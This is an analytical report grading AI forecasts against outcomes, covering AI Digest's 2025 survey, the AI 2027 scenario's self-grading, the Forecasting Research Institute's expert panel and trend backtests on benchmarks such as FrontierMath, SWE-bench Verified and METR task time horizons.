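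Each group is better judged against the score available when it answered. The early group's skill was about 0.2 against the 2% score, and the later group's was about 0.4 against the 24% score, but the combined forecast's skill was above 0.95 against either. A retrospective panel should therefore record when each person answered, even in a survey that was open for only seven weeks.

The later group may have given too much weight to o3's result. A small group on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which asked the same questions, was further off, with a median of 65.7% in February 2025. The starting score was also not strictly comparable with the outcome, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing and the 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%.

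### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these could attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score. It had set up 39 of the original benchmark's 40 tasks, and its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them.

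The outdated starting score probably contributed to the error too. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points from 35%. The same rise from the true record of 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. This assumes respondents reasoned from the starting score, and many of those who ignored the trend may not have.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, and some that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it. Others noted that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast a score near 90%. That last argument relied on o3's score of 71.7%, which did not count. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the following April, also forecast too high a score, 85% by mid-2025.

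Epoch AI found all these arguments reasonable and was slightly puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%, also set by Claude Opus 4.5. Probably only 5% to 10% of the test's questions are faulty. But when Epoch AI pooled its own runs of many models, it found 87% of the problems were ones that at least one model had solved. To reach the median forecast of 88%, one system would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined. Still, a 7-point miss on a one-year forecast is small, and Epoch AI doubted that forecasters should learn much from it.

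### Disputable outcomes on RE-Bench and OSWorld

RE-Bench has no 100%. Its makers at METR set 0 as the score of the code that an AI system starts with and 1 as that of a strong reference solution by an expert, so a system can score above 1 by improving on the expert. There is still a limit. The survey materials gave an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks, and these average

(1.36 + 2.53 + 1.25 + 1.81 + 2.51 + 1.80 + 1.48) ÷ 7 = 1.82

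Some respondents forecast more than this. They may have disagreed with the estimates, and Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0. Epoch AI suspects these respondents hadn't considered a ceiling.

The outcome of 1.13 is less certain than the forecast's tiny error implies. The question covered all seven tasks, but the score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The overall result would have been 0.98 if the model had averaged 0.61 on the other two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might also have scored higher, but nobody had published results for them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) judged the model's total still well below the level that would trigger an alert about automated AI research, even though a score above 1 sounds as if AI had overtaken expert researchers.

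The OSWorld outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The new figure matches a result that the company Simular (2025) announced on 16 December and is just above the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved. The change doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points and lowered the overall skill, calculated with the first published starting scores, from 0.78 to 0.75.

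Even the revised outcome is open to challenge. Simular's system runs several agents and picks the best attempt, which is legitimate only if it chooses without seeing the test's grading. Another developer, The AGI Company, reported 76.3%, which would raise the error to 16 points. The test also changed after the forecasts were made. XLANG, which maintains it, fixed more than 300 problems during 2025, so some of the apparent rise from 24.5% could be due to the repairs.

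### Ranges, and short against long timelines

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about two in five did. On the benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained the outcome, with the share varying from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The overall share is close to the ideal 80% and much better than in the Metaculus tournament, where the ranges were too narrow. But all 684 ranges concern the same five outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of calibration than 684 independent forecasts would be.

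People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later, on a leaderboard where scores ranged from about −6 to 2. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The AI Futures Project says that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, AI would "naively" seem to be on track for 2030. The comparison between the two groups undermines this inference, because if people with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, accuracy on benchmarks is no reason to prefer the earlier date. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future scores but disagree about how much the scores matter. That is mainly what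 divides Eli Lifland, who then expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades.

### Revenue and risk levels

Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

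An outdated starting figure again explains part of the miss. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing two-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8 times. Forecasters outside the survey made a similar error. In March 2025, the nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a median of $17.5 billion, and the Metaculus forecast did not reach $29.9 billion until August.

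Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in four areas. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both increases happened. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but Epoch AI counts that increase as having happened too. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework.

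The three graded forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the question on chemical and biological threats ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it measured these threats. Without that question the average is 0.14, so whether the forecasters look skilful depends on a single ruling.

### The survey for 2026

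AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and cannot be fully graded until the year ends. One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's task time horizon. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the question's rules, which exclude systems that get many attempts with automatic grading or that cost more than paying a human to do the same work. The answer comes from a line fitted through a year of record-setting models, so a single result near the deadline should matter less than it did for MATH in 2022.

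Another question asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The record was 154 in January. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast 169 for the end of 2026 in a post on Planned Obsolescence. By the middle of the year, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page listed a best score of 173. Cotra also expected about 80% on FrontierMath's original problems. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* were 99% sure that the record would reach at least that in 2026.

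Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she soon judged her 2026 forecasts about software too low. One year of accurate or slightly optimistic forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecaster's next predictions will be too high or too low, even at the same horizon.

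## The AI 2027 scenario and other narratives graded against events

In April 2025, ten weeks after AI Digest's survey closed, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, automate coding in early 2027, and are much better than humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. It includes dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so readers can check it against events. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have graded it several times.

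### One path instead of a distribution

A scenario gives a single value for each quantity. *AI 2027* predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the actual record was 74.5%. Graders can measure that miss, but they can't score the authors' calibration from a point estimate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe 2027 as their modal, or single most likely, year for human-level AI. Their medians were later because they gave some probability to much later dates and none to dates already past. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best company engineer does, arrives in March 2027. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives Kokotajlo's median for this as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030.

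Choosing the most likely event at every step has a further drawback, which Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something dramatic happens. The most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing does, so a story built this way would contain no dramatic events at all. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is

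1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%

Lifland thinks the authors probably included too few such events. They also had to invent details they considered unlikely. For example, he recalls putting the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Counting the details that came true would therefore be a poor test, and the authors mainly grade the speed of events.

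### The pace of progress multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, express speed as a multiplier. A value of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the workings in a spreadsheet. The most direct calculation that fits their definition, for a score on a fixed date, is

pace = actual rise ÷ predicted rise

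They give 72% as the starting score for SWE-bench Verified, so the pace is

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19

Other calculations also fit the definition, so this illustration may differ from the figure in their spreadsheet. The result depends heavily on the starting score. The 72% is probably o3's score with five attempts, and the table compares it with the single-attempt record of 62%.

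| Starting score | Pace in points | Pace in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 62% | 0.54 | 0.47 |

If the scenario instead gives a date for reaching a certain level, the natural way to calculate the pace is to divide the predicted time by the actual time. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The predicted time was two to three months and the actual time was about six, so the pace was roughly 0.4.

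The multiplier can also be converted into skill against a baseline of no change. If the pace m is below 1, the scenario's error is (1 − m) times the predicted rise, and the baseline's error is m times the predicted rise. This gives

skill = 1 − (1 − m) ÷ m = 2 − 1/m

A pace of 0.65 converts to a skill of 0.46, and a pace of 0.5 to a skill of zero. Below 0.5, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, measured from a starting score of 72%, the skill is −3.2. The conversion works only for a single quantity, because large misses in opposite directions can cancel out in an average pace.

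### Combining the predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions by category before averaging, and different ways of doing so gave 58% to 66%. Without grouping, the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, as a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains. Computing power was mostly on pace. If those seven predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged

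(15 × 0.75 − 7) ÷ 8 = 0.53

The authors' findings cover five areas: benchmarks, task time horizons, company finances, computing power, and how much AI speeds up its own development. Giving each area equal weight, with computing power at 1 and the rest at 0.53, produces 62%, which is within the published range. The authors prefer to grade by area, although this gives them the worse grade. Their reason is sensible: most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI system.

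The forecast for uplift, Lifland and Kokotajlo's term for the speed-up of AI development, scored especially badly, mostly because they had overestimated uplift at the start of the story. They now think that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed it to be at the start. Suppose they had put it at 1.2 in early 2025 and predicted 1.4 by the end of the year, but now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift would have grown by as much as they predicted, but the pace measured from their original starting figure would be zero.

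The authors' medians also implied a pace slower than the scenario's, so a pace of 65% is not a clear failure. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was 33 to 44 months away, which implies a pace of 50% to 70% if he expected everything to be slower by the same proportion. Lifland's median of 2030 implies 30% to 40%. By this rough comparison, events in 2025 moved about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and considerably faster than Lifland expected.

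The authors also use the multiplier to adjust the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes a constant pace, and the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the advance further.

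### How the grade changed during 2026

The pace did not stay constant. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, a note added to the February grading raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

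| Date of grading | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | Predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
| July 2026 | About 75% | Preliminary analysis of newer data |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | Revised set of predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | AI-driven acceleration only |

The figures for February and August aren't directly comparable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping the benchmark predictions removed the large miss on SWE-bench Verified and probably raised the grade, but the computing predictions had mostly done well, so the net effect is unclear. Leaving out old predictions is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a retrospective panel has to keep them so that a forecaster's early mistakes stay on the record.

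The November result concerns uplift, the area that had scored worst. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The estimate covers only one company and is very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Even so, it shows that the February grade for uplift was a poor guide to the following year.

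### The mistaken curve

The authors grade progress on METR's 80% task time horizon against two trajectories. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of one and 0.66 times the pace of the other, based on the same measurements.

The lower grade is for the curve that they published in April 2025. They had intended each doubling of the time horizon to take 15% less time than the one before. Because of a bug, the 15% applied to each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so a horizon of 16 minutes becomes 256 minutes and then 65,536 minutes (about 1,100 hours). The first step contains four ordinary doublings and the second contains eight. If the second step takes 85% as long as the first, its doublings take on average only

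0.85 × 4/8 = 0.425

times as long, a much sharper acceleration than the authors intended. The resulting curve was too high during 2025, although it reached a similar point by the start of 2027.

The higher grade is for a trajectory from the authors' forecasting model. They ran the model many times, kept the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and took a central one. The published curve did not come from this model. Lifland had planned to replace it with one that did, but ran out of time before publication.

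If time horizons are one of five equally weighted categories, using 1.04 instead of 0.66 raises the overall pace by about 8 percentage points.

The published curve is the fairer one to grade for a track record, because readers saw it before the outcomes. The authors selected the central trajectory afterwards, when they already knew most of the results for 2025. Two of them had also judged the forecast by the published curve. When OpenAI's new models came close to it in 2025, Scott Alexander said the results seemed to support their prediction, and Kokotajlo called them consistent with it but added that it was "way too early to call".

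The authors reply that the central trajectory was lower in 2025, so comparing the new models with it would have made their case for rapid progress look stronger. They are right, and 1.04 is the better figure for judging whether their model was sound. But a forecaster allowed to replace a published number with the intended one after seeing the result would have an advantage over the rest of a panel. The panel could record both figures and score only the published one.

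### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*AI 2027* has been public for only 20 months. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, allows a longer test. He wrote it in August 2021, the same month Hypermind's forecasters were predicting 12.7% on MATH, and it contains a story for each year up to 2026.

The essay is highly regarded. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting the explosion of chatbots and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both became central to AI, and few people expected them in 2021. But a list of successes doesn't show what share of the essay's predictions came true. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda, one of its major themes, has been less effective than he feared.

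Most of the essay's predictions, such as an explosion of chatbots, are too qualitative for a retrospective panel to grade. One exception is that AI systems match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a system that finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. If that counts, the milestone took 15 months instead of at least 41, so progress was at least 2.7 times as fast as predicted. The essay also puts the largest models of 2023 at about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is hard to grade because most of the leading companies had stopped publishing the sizes of their models.

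The essay is strong evidence that one person foresaw the general direction of AI five years ahead. People still discuss it largely because its predictions turned out well, so it is much weaker evidence that scenarios are a reliable way to forecast.

### Authors and outsiders as graders

*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider in autumn 2025, grades the scenario more generously than its own authors did, even though they had an incentive to be generous. It puts events only about a month behind the scenario and counts every prediction for August as essentially fulfilled by the end of September. A one-month delay over the first four or five months means events moved at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. That is hard to reconcile with SWE-bench Verified, where the record was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

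Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. He relies partly on the authors' own range of 70% to 90%, so his verdict isn't fully independent. He also compared revenue separately. The scenario puts the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much.

Grading the qualitative predictions takes more judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of those for 2025 as on pace, but admitted that some were easy. One, that companies would write documents describing how their models should behave, was already true at publication. They also recorded misses, such as the leading company's three-to-nine-month lead over its rivals in the story, when they judged the real lead to be at most two months. In August they added that the Chinese government had not concentrated the country's AI research in the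 way the story describes for mid-2026.

Outsiders were most useful in checking the model behind the scenario. The pseudonymous critic titotal noticed that the published curve did not come from the model and found a separate bug that made the model predict a superhuman coder nine months too early. After the authors addressed problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, one version of the model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. Grading the benchmark predictions could not have revealed these errors, since a faulty model can produce a good forecast by luck.

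Other forecasters limit their discretion in advance. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for every verdict. Its latest grading recorded two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The success rate is 20% if the partial successes count for nothing and 70% if they count in full, and the report tells readers to be suspicious of partial successes. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the approach of human-level AI, lists the conditions under which its grades would change. A scenario like *AI 2027* could do the same by fixing the starting scores, the official curve and the weight of each category on the day of publication.

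## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a later project of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), specifies in advance many details that *AI 2027* left open. For each benchmark question, FRI gives a starting score, names who will judge the outcome and explains what happens if the test changes. Panel members have answered surveys of five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025, and FRI plans to continue for three years.

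### Membership and method

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also describes two comparison groups, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. FRI recruited most of the public group from people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, so they probably take forecasting more seriously than the average American.

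The experts who joined differed somewhat from those FRI invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to the underrepresented groups, and says that doing so hardly changes the results. But weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the laboratory employees who joined and those who declined.

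Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and FRI adds accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or roughly eight minutes per question. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

For most numerical questions, respondents give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for several future dates. FRI fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. About 49% of the variance in the combined forecast comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts, so a typical expert's range reflects only about half of the total.

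### FrontierMath

In its first survey, in summer 2025, FRI asked panelists to forecast the best score on the main part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems. The record was then 19%. The table shows each group's median forecast, with the medians of its members' 25th and 75th percentile forecasts in brackets.

| Date asked about | Experts | Public | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
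| 1 January 2026 | 31% (23% to 41%) | 27% (20% to 35%) | 40.7% |
| 1 January 2028 | 55% (38% to 70%) | 38% (28% to 50%) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 1 January 2031 | 75% (52% to 93%) | 50% (36% to 65%) | 94% by September 2026 |

FRI reports that superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts. The 94% figure comes from Todd, who has been on the panel since August 2025.

The forecasts for January 2026 were too low, but they were closer than a baseline of no change from 19%. The experts missed by 9.7 percentage points and the baseline by 21.7, which gives the experts a skill score of 1 − 9.7/21.7 = 0.55. The public's skill score was 0.37. The outcome fell just inside the typical expert's middle range and outside the public's. In August, while the panel was still new, a Google model scored 29%, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

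The longer forecasts look far worse. AI scored 94% more than four years before the end of 2030, which is above the typical expert's 75th percentile for that date. About 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of at least 90% by then.

The respondents' written reasons help explain the low forecasts. Some thought the fastest progress was over, and others thought there was too little good training data for advanced mathematics. One wrote, "I don't think current companies are focused on solving math." Respondents with high forecasts often pointed to older benchmarks, such as MATH, where scores had risen from very low to very high in about three years. That comparison was a better guide than the arguments that FrontierMath was different.

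### The corrected version of FrontierMath

FRI may not end up using the 94% score. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch AI released a new version of the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In the part the panel forecast, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. A score from September is therefore probably for the new version.

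FRI had planned for such a change. If Epoch AI alters the problems, FRI will try to have the leading models tested on the set as it stood in April 2025. On that set, a system could solve a faulty problem correctly and still lose the point. If this happened on all 128 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would score only

(300 − 128) ÷ 300 = 57%

The experts' median for January 2028 is 55%, so in this extreme case their forecast would appear almost exactly right because of mistakes in the test. The real ceiling is probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always make its recorded answer wrong. Even so, the official result could be well below 94%, and some of the rise from 40.7% may come from the corrections. The January 2026 outcome isn't affected because it predates the new version.

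Scores also depend on test conditions. Epoch AI lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) on each problem. FRI set no limit of its own and relied on whatever score Epoch AI reported. In 2025, when the official record was 19%, one respondent suspected that existing models could already score well over 30% with enough computing power.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

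The fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

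This looks like one of the panel's worst misses, but the test is very small. According to a comment published with FRI's post, the set had only 15 hard problems. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%, so the model's underlying success rate could have been close to the experts' forecast for 2026.

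The choice of outcome adds to this problem. The benchmark's makers publish new sets of problems, but FRI says the result can't now fall below 33%, so a lucky score on one set counts permanently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hard problem. It will solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. If it attempts four such sets, the chance of doing so at least once rises to

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 50%

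A forecaster should therefore predict the highest of several noisy scores, which will usually exceed every model's true ability. Some of the experts may not have allowed for this.

Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. He may be using a different set of problems or a later result. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure, by 19 points on the lower one and 39 on Todd's.

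### The 80% task time horizon

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about METR's stricter measure, the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the record by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

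On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came within 24 minutes of the superforecasters'. The groups had expected a little more than one doubling in eight months, and most of that increase happened in less than three weeks. A few respondents may have seen the result before answering, which would have raised the medians slightly.

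FRI also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. Comparing these answers with the forecasts for 2026 shows how fast each group expected progress to be afterwards. For the experts, the number of further doublings is

log₂(8 ÷ 3.4) = 1.23

Their median date was 2030. If we take that as the middle of 2030, it is about 42 months after the end of 2026, which implies one doubling every 34 months.

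| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time during 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

All three groups' forecasts imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible, because FRI asked for a length of time in one and a year in the other. But in the AI Impacts surveys, people asked for a year tended to give earlier dates, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The respondents may have been reluctant to extend a fast trend for more than a few months. The implied slowdowns are a harder test of the panel than the December forecasts, and we won't know the result for some time.

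### Changed minds and changed membership

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys. Losses like this can change a panel's average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 77% of the members first answered 8.0 on some scale and the other 23% answered 7.4, for an average of 7.86. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 8.0.

FRI can avoid this by comparing the same people's answers at different times. In the first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, it asked people to rate, on a scale from 5 to 10, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from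 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The same people answered each time, so the increases reflect changed minds, but they are small. FRI reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Members' views on AI's importance changed little over the nine months, even though AI beat most of the panel's benchmark forecasts in that time.

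The superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did, which halved the gap between the groups. They expected slightly faster progress on the time horizon than the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress. Their median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, using a strict definition and assuming it arrives this century.

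Repeating a question helps only if it is well worded. In the first survey, FRI asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, then reported the average answers as the chances of each scenario. But someone certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 25% chance of occurring. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that the slow scenario assumes more progress than many forecasters expect. The benchmark questions avoid both problems because they ask for a score.

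### Accuracy results so far

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the panel's first results in November 2025, it said it would assess the accuracy of individuals and groups as questions resolved. It has since compared some medians with outcomes, but its reports have mainly presented new forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth survey, shows how strictly FRI applies its rules. When the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, FRI ruled that this did not count as restricting a model's release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

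Todd published his own scorecard in October 2026. He covers several groups of forecasters and concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress. He also grades himself and describes his forecasts for the panel as formal but rushed.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest result he gives |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
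| 80% task time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

By his count, three of the five forecasts were within his ranges and the other two predicted much too little progress. Those two misses are final, since a record can't go down, but the time horizon and revenue forecasts could still prove too high or too low. Grading forecasts early tends to catch only those that were too low.

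Todd's first forecast is probably misdated. FRI asked for forecasts of FrontierMath scores on 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not at the end of 2026. Todd says he was more optimistic than most, but his 32% is well below the roughly 43% that the experts' medians imply for the end of 2026. The experts' median for 1 January 2026 was 31%, which fits his description. If he meant that date, his forecast, made roughly five months ahead, missed by about 9 points rather than more than 60.

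Todd is a member of the panel, and he discusses only a few of the around 50 questions FRI had asked by the ninth survey. His selection may favour subjects where AI made news. He also writes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The panel's figures support this for the public, but the superforecasters were close to the experts on FrontierMath and slightly ahead of them on the time horizon.

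One of his examples supports the opposite conclusion, because the forecasters overestimated growth. He says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. But FRI had told them that the starting figure was 2%, based on an early draft of a study that was later revised to put it at about 4.1%. The forecasters expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised figure.

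### Todd's explanation of his errors

Todd gives two main reasons for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. He also misjudged how quickly low scores grow, because he had not fully appreciated that a gain of a few percentage points near zero can be a large step on the logit scale.

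FrontierMath allows a rough test of the second reason. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, and a forecaster could have extended that trend in either percentage points or logits.

| Date | Trend in points | Trend in logits | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 34% | 77% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 98% | 94% |

Todd's lesson would have worked well for September but badly for January, when the logit trend was 36 points too high. Both trends are fragile because a score of 1% is only about three problems, and the September record probably comes from the corrected test. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The best evidence of this is his time horizon forecast, but its dates have not quite arrived.

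His first reason fits the panel's forecasts better. Even the slower of the two trends, the straight line in percentage points, would have reached 77% by January 2028. The median expert predicted 55%, so the experts must have expected progress on FrontierMath to slow considerably, whichever scale they had in mind.

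## Trend extrapolations and backtests

Extending a trend mechanically avoids judgments like the FRI panel's expectation that progress on FrontierMath would slow. It also lets researchers test a method on old data instead of waiting years for results.

### How a backtest works

A backtest is a test of a forecasting method on past data. The analyst picks a cutoff date, fits a curve to earlier data, predicts the later results and measures the errors, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats.

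METR's task time horizons make a small example. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and GPT-4, from March 2023, had one of 5.4 minutes (324 seconds). The number of doublings between them is

log₂(324 ÷ 2) = 7.3

or one every 203 days. With the cutoff just after GPT-4, that pace predicts 73 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. METR measured 94 minutes, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 1.3. The analyst then moves the cutoff to o3 and predicts Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. (METR fits its own trend to all the record-setting models, not just the first and last.)

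| Last model before the cutoff | Model predicted | Tasks | Predicted | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | o3 | Original | 73 min | 94 min | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | o3 | Revised | 38 min | 121 min | 3.2 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 206 min | 289 min | 1.4 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 271 min | 320 min | 1.2 |

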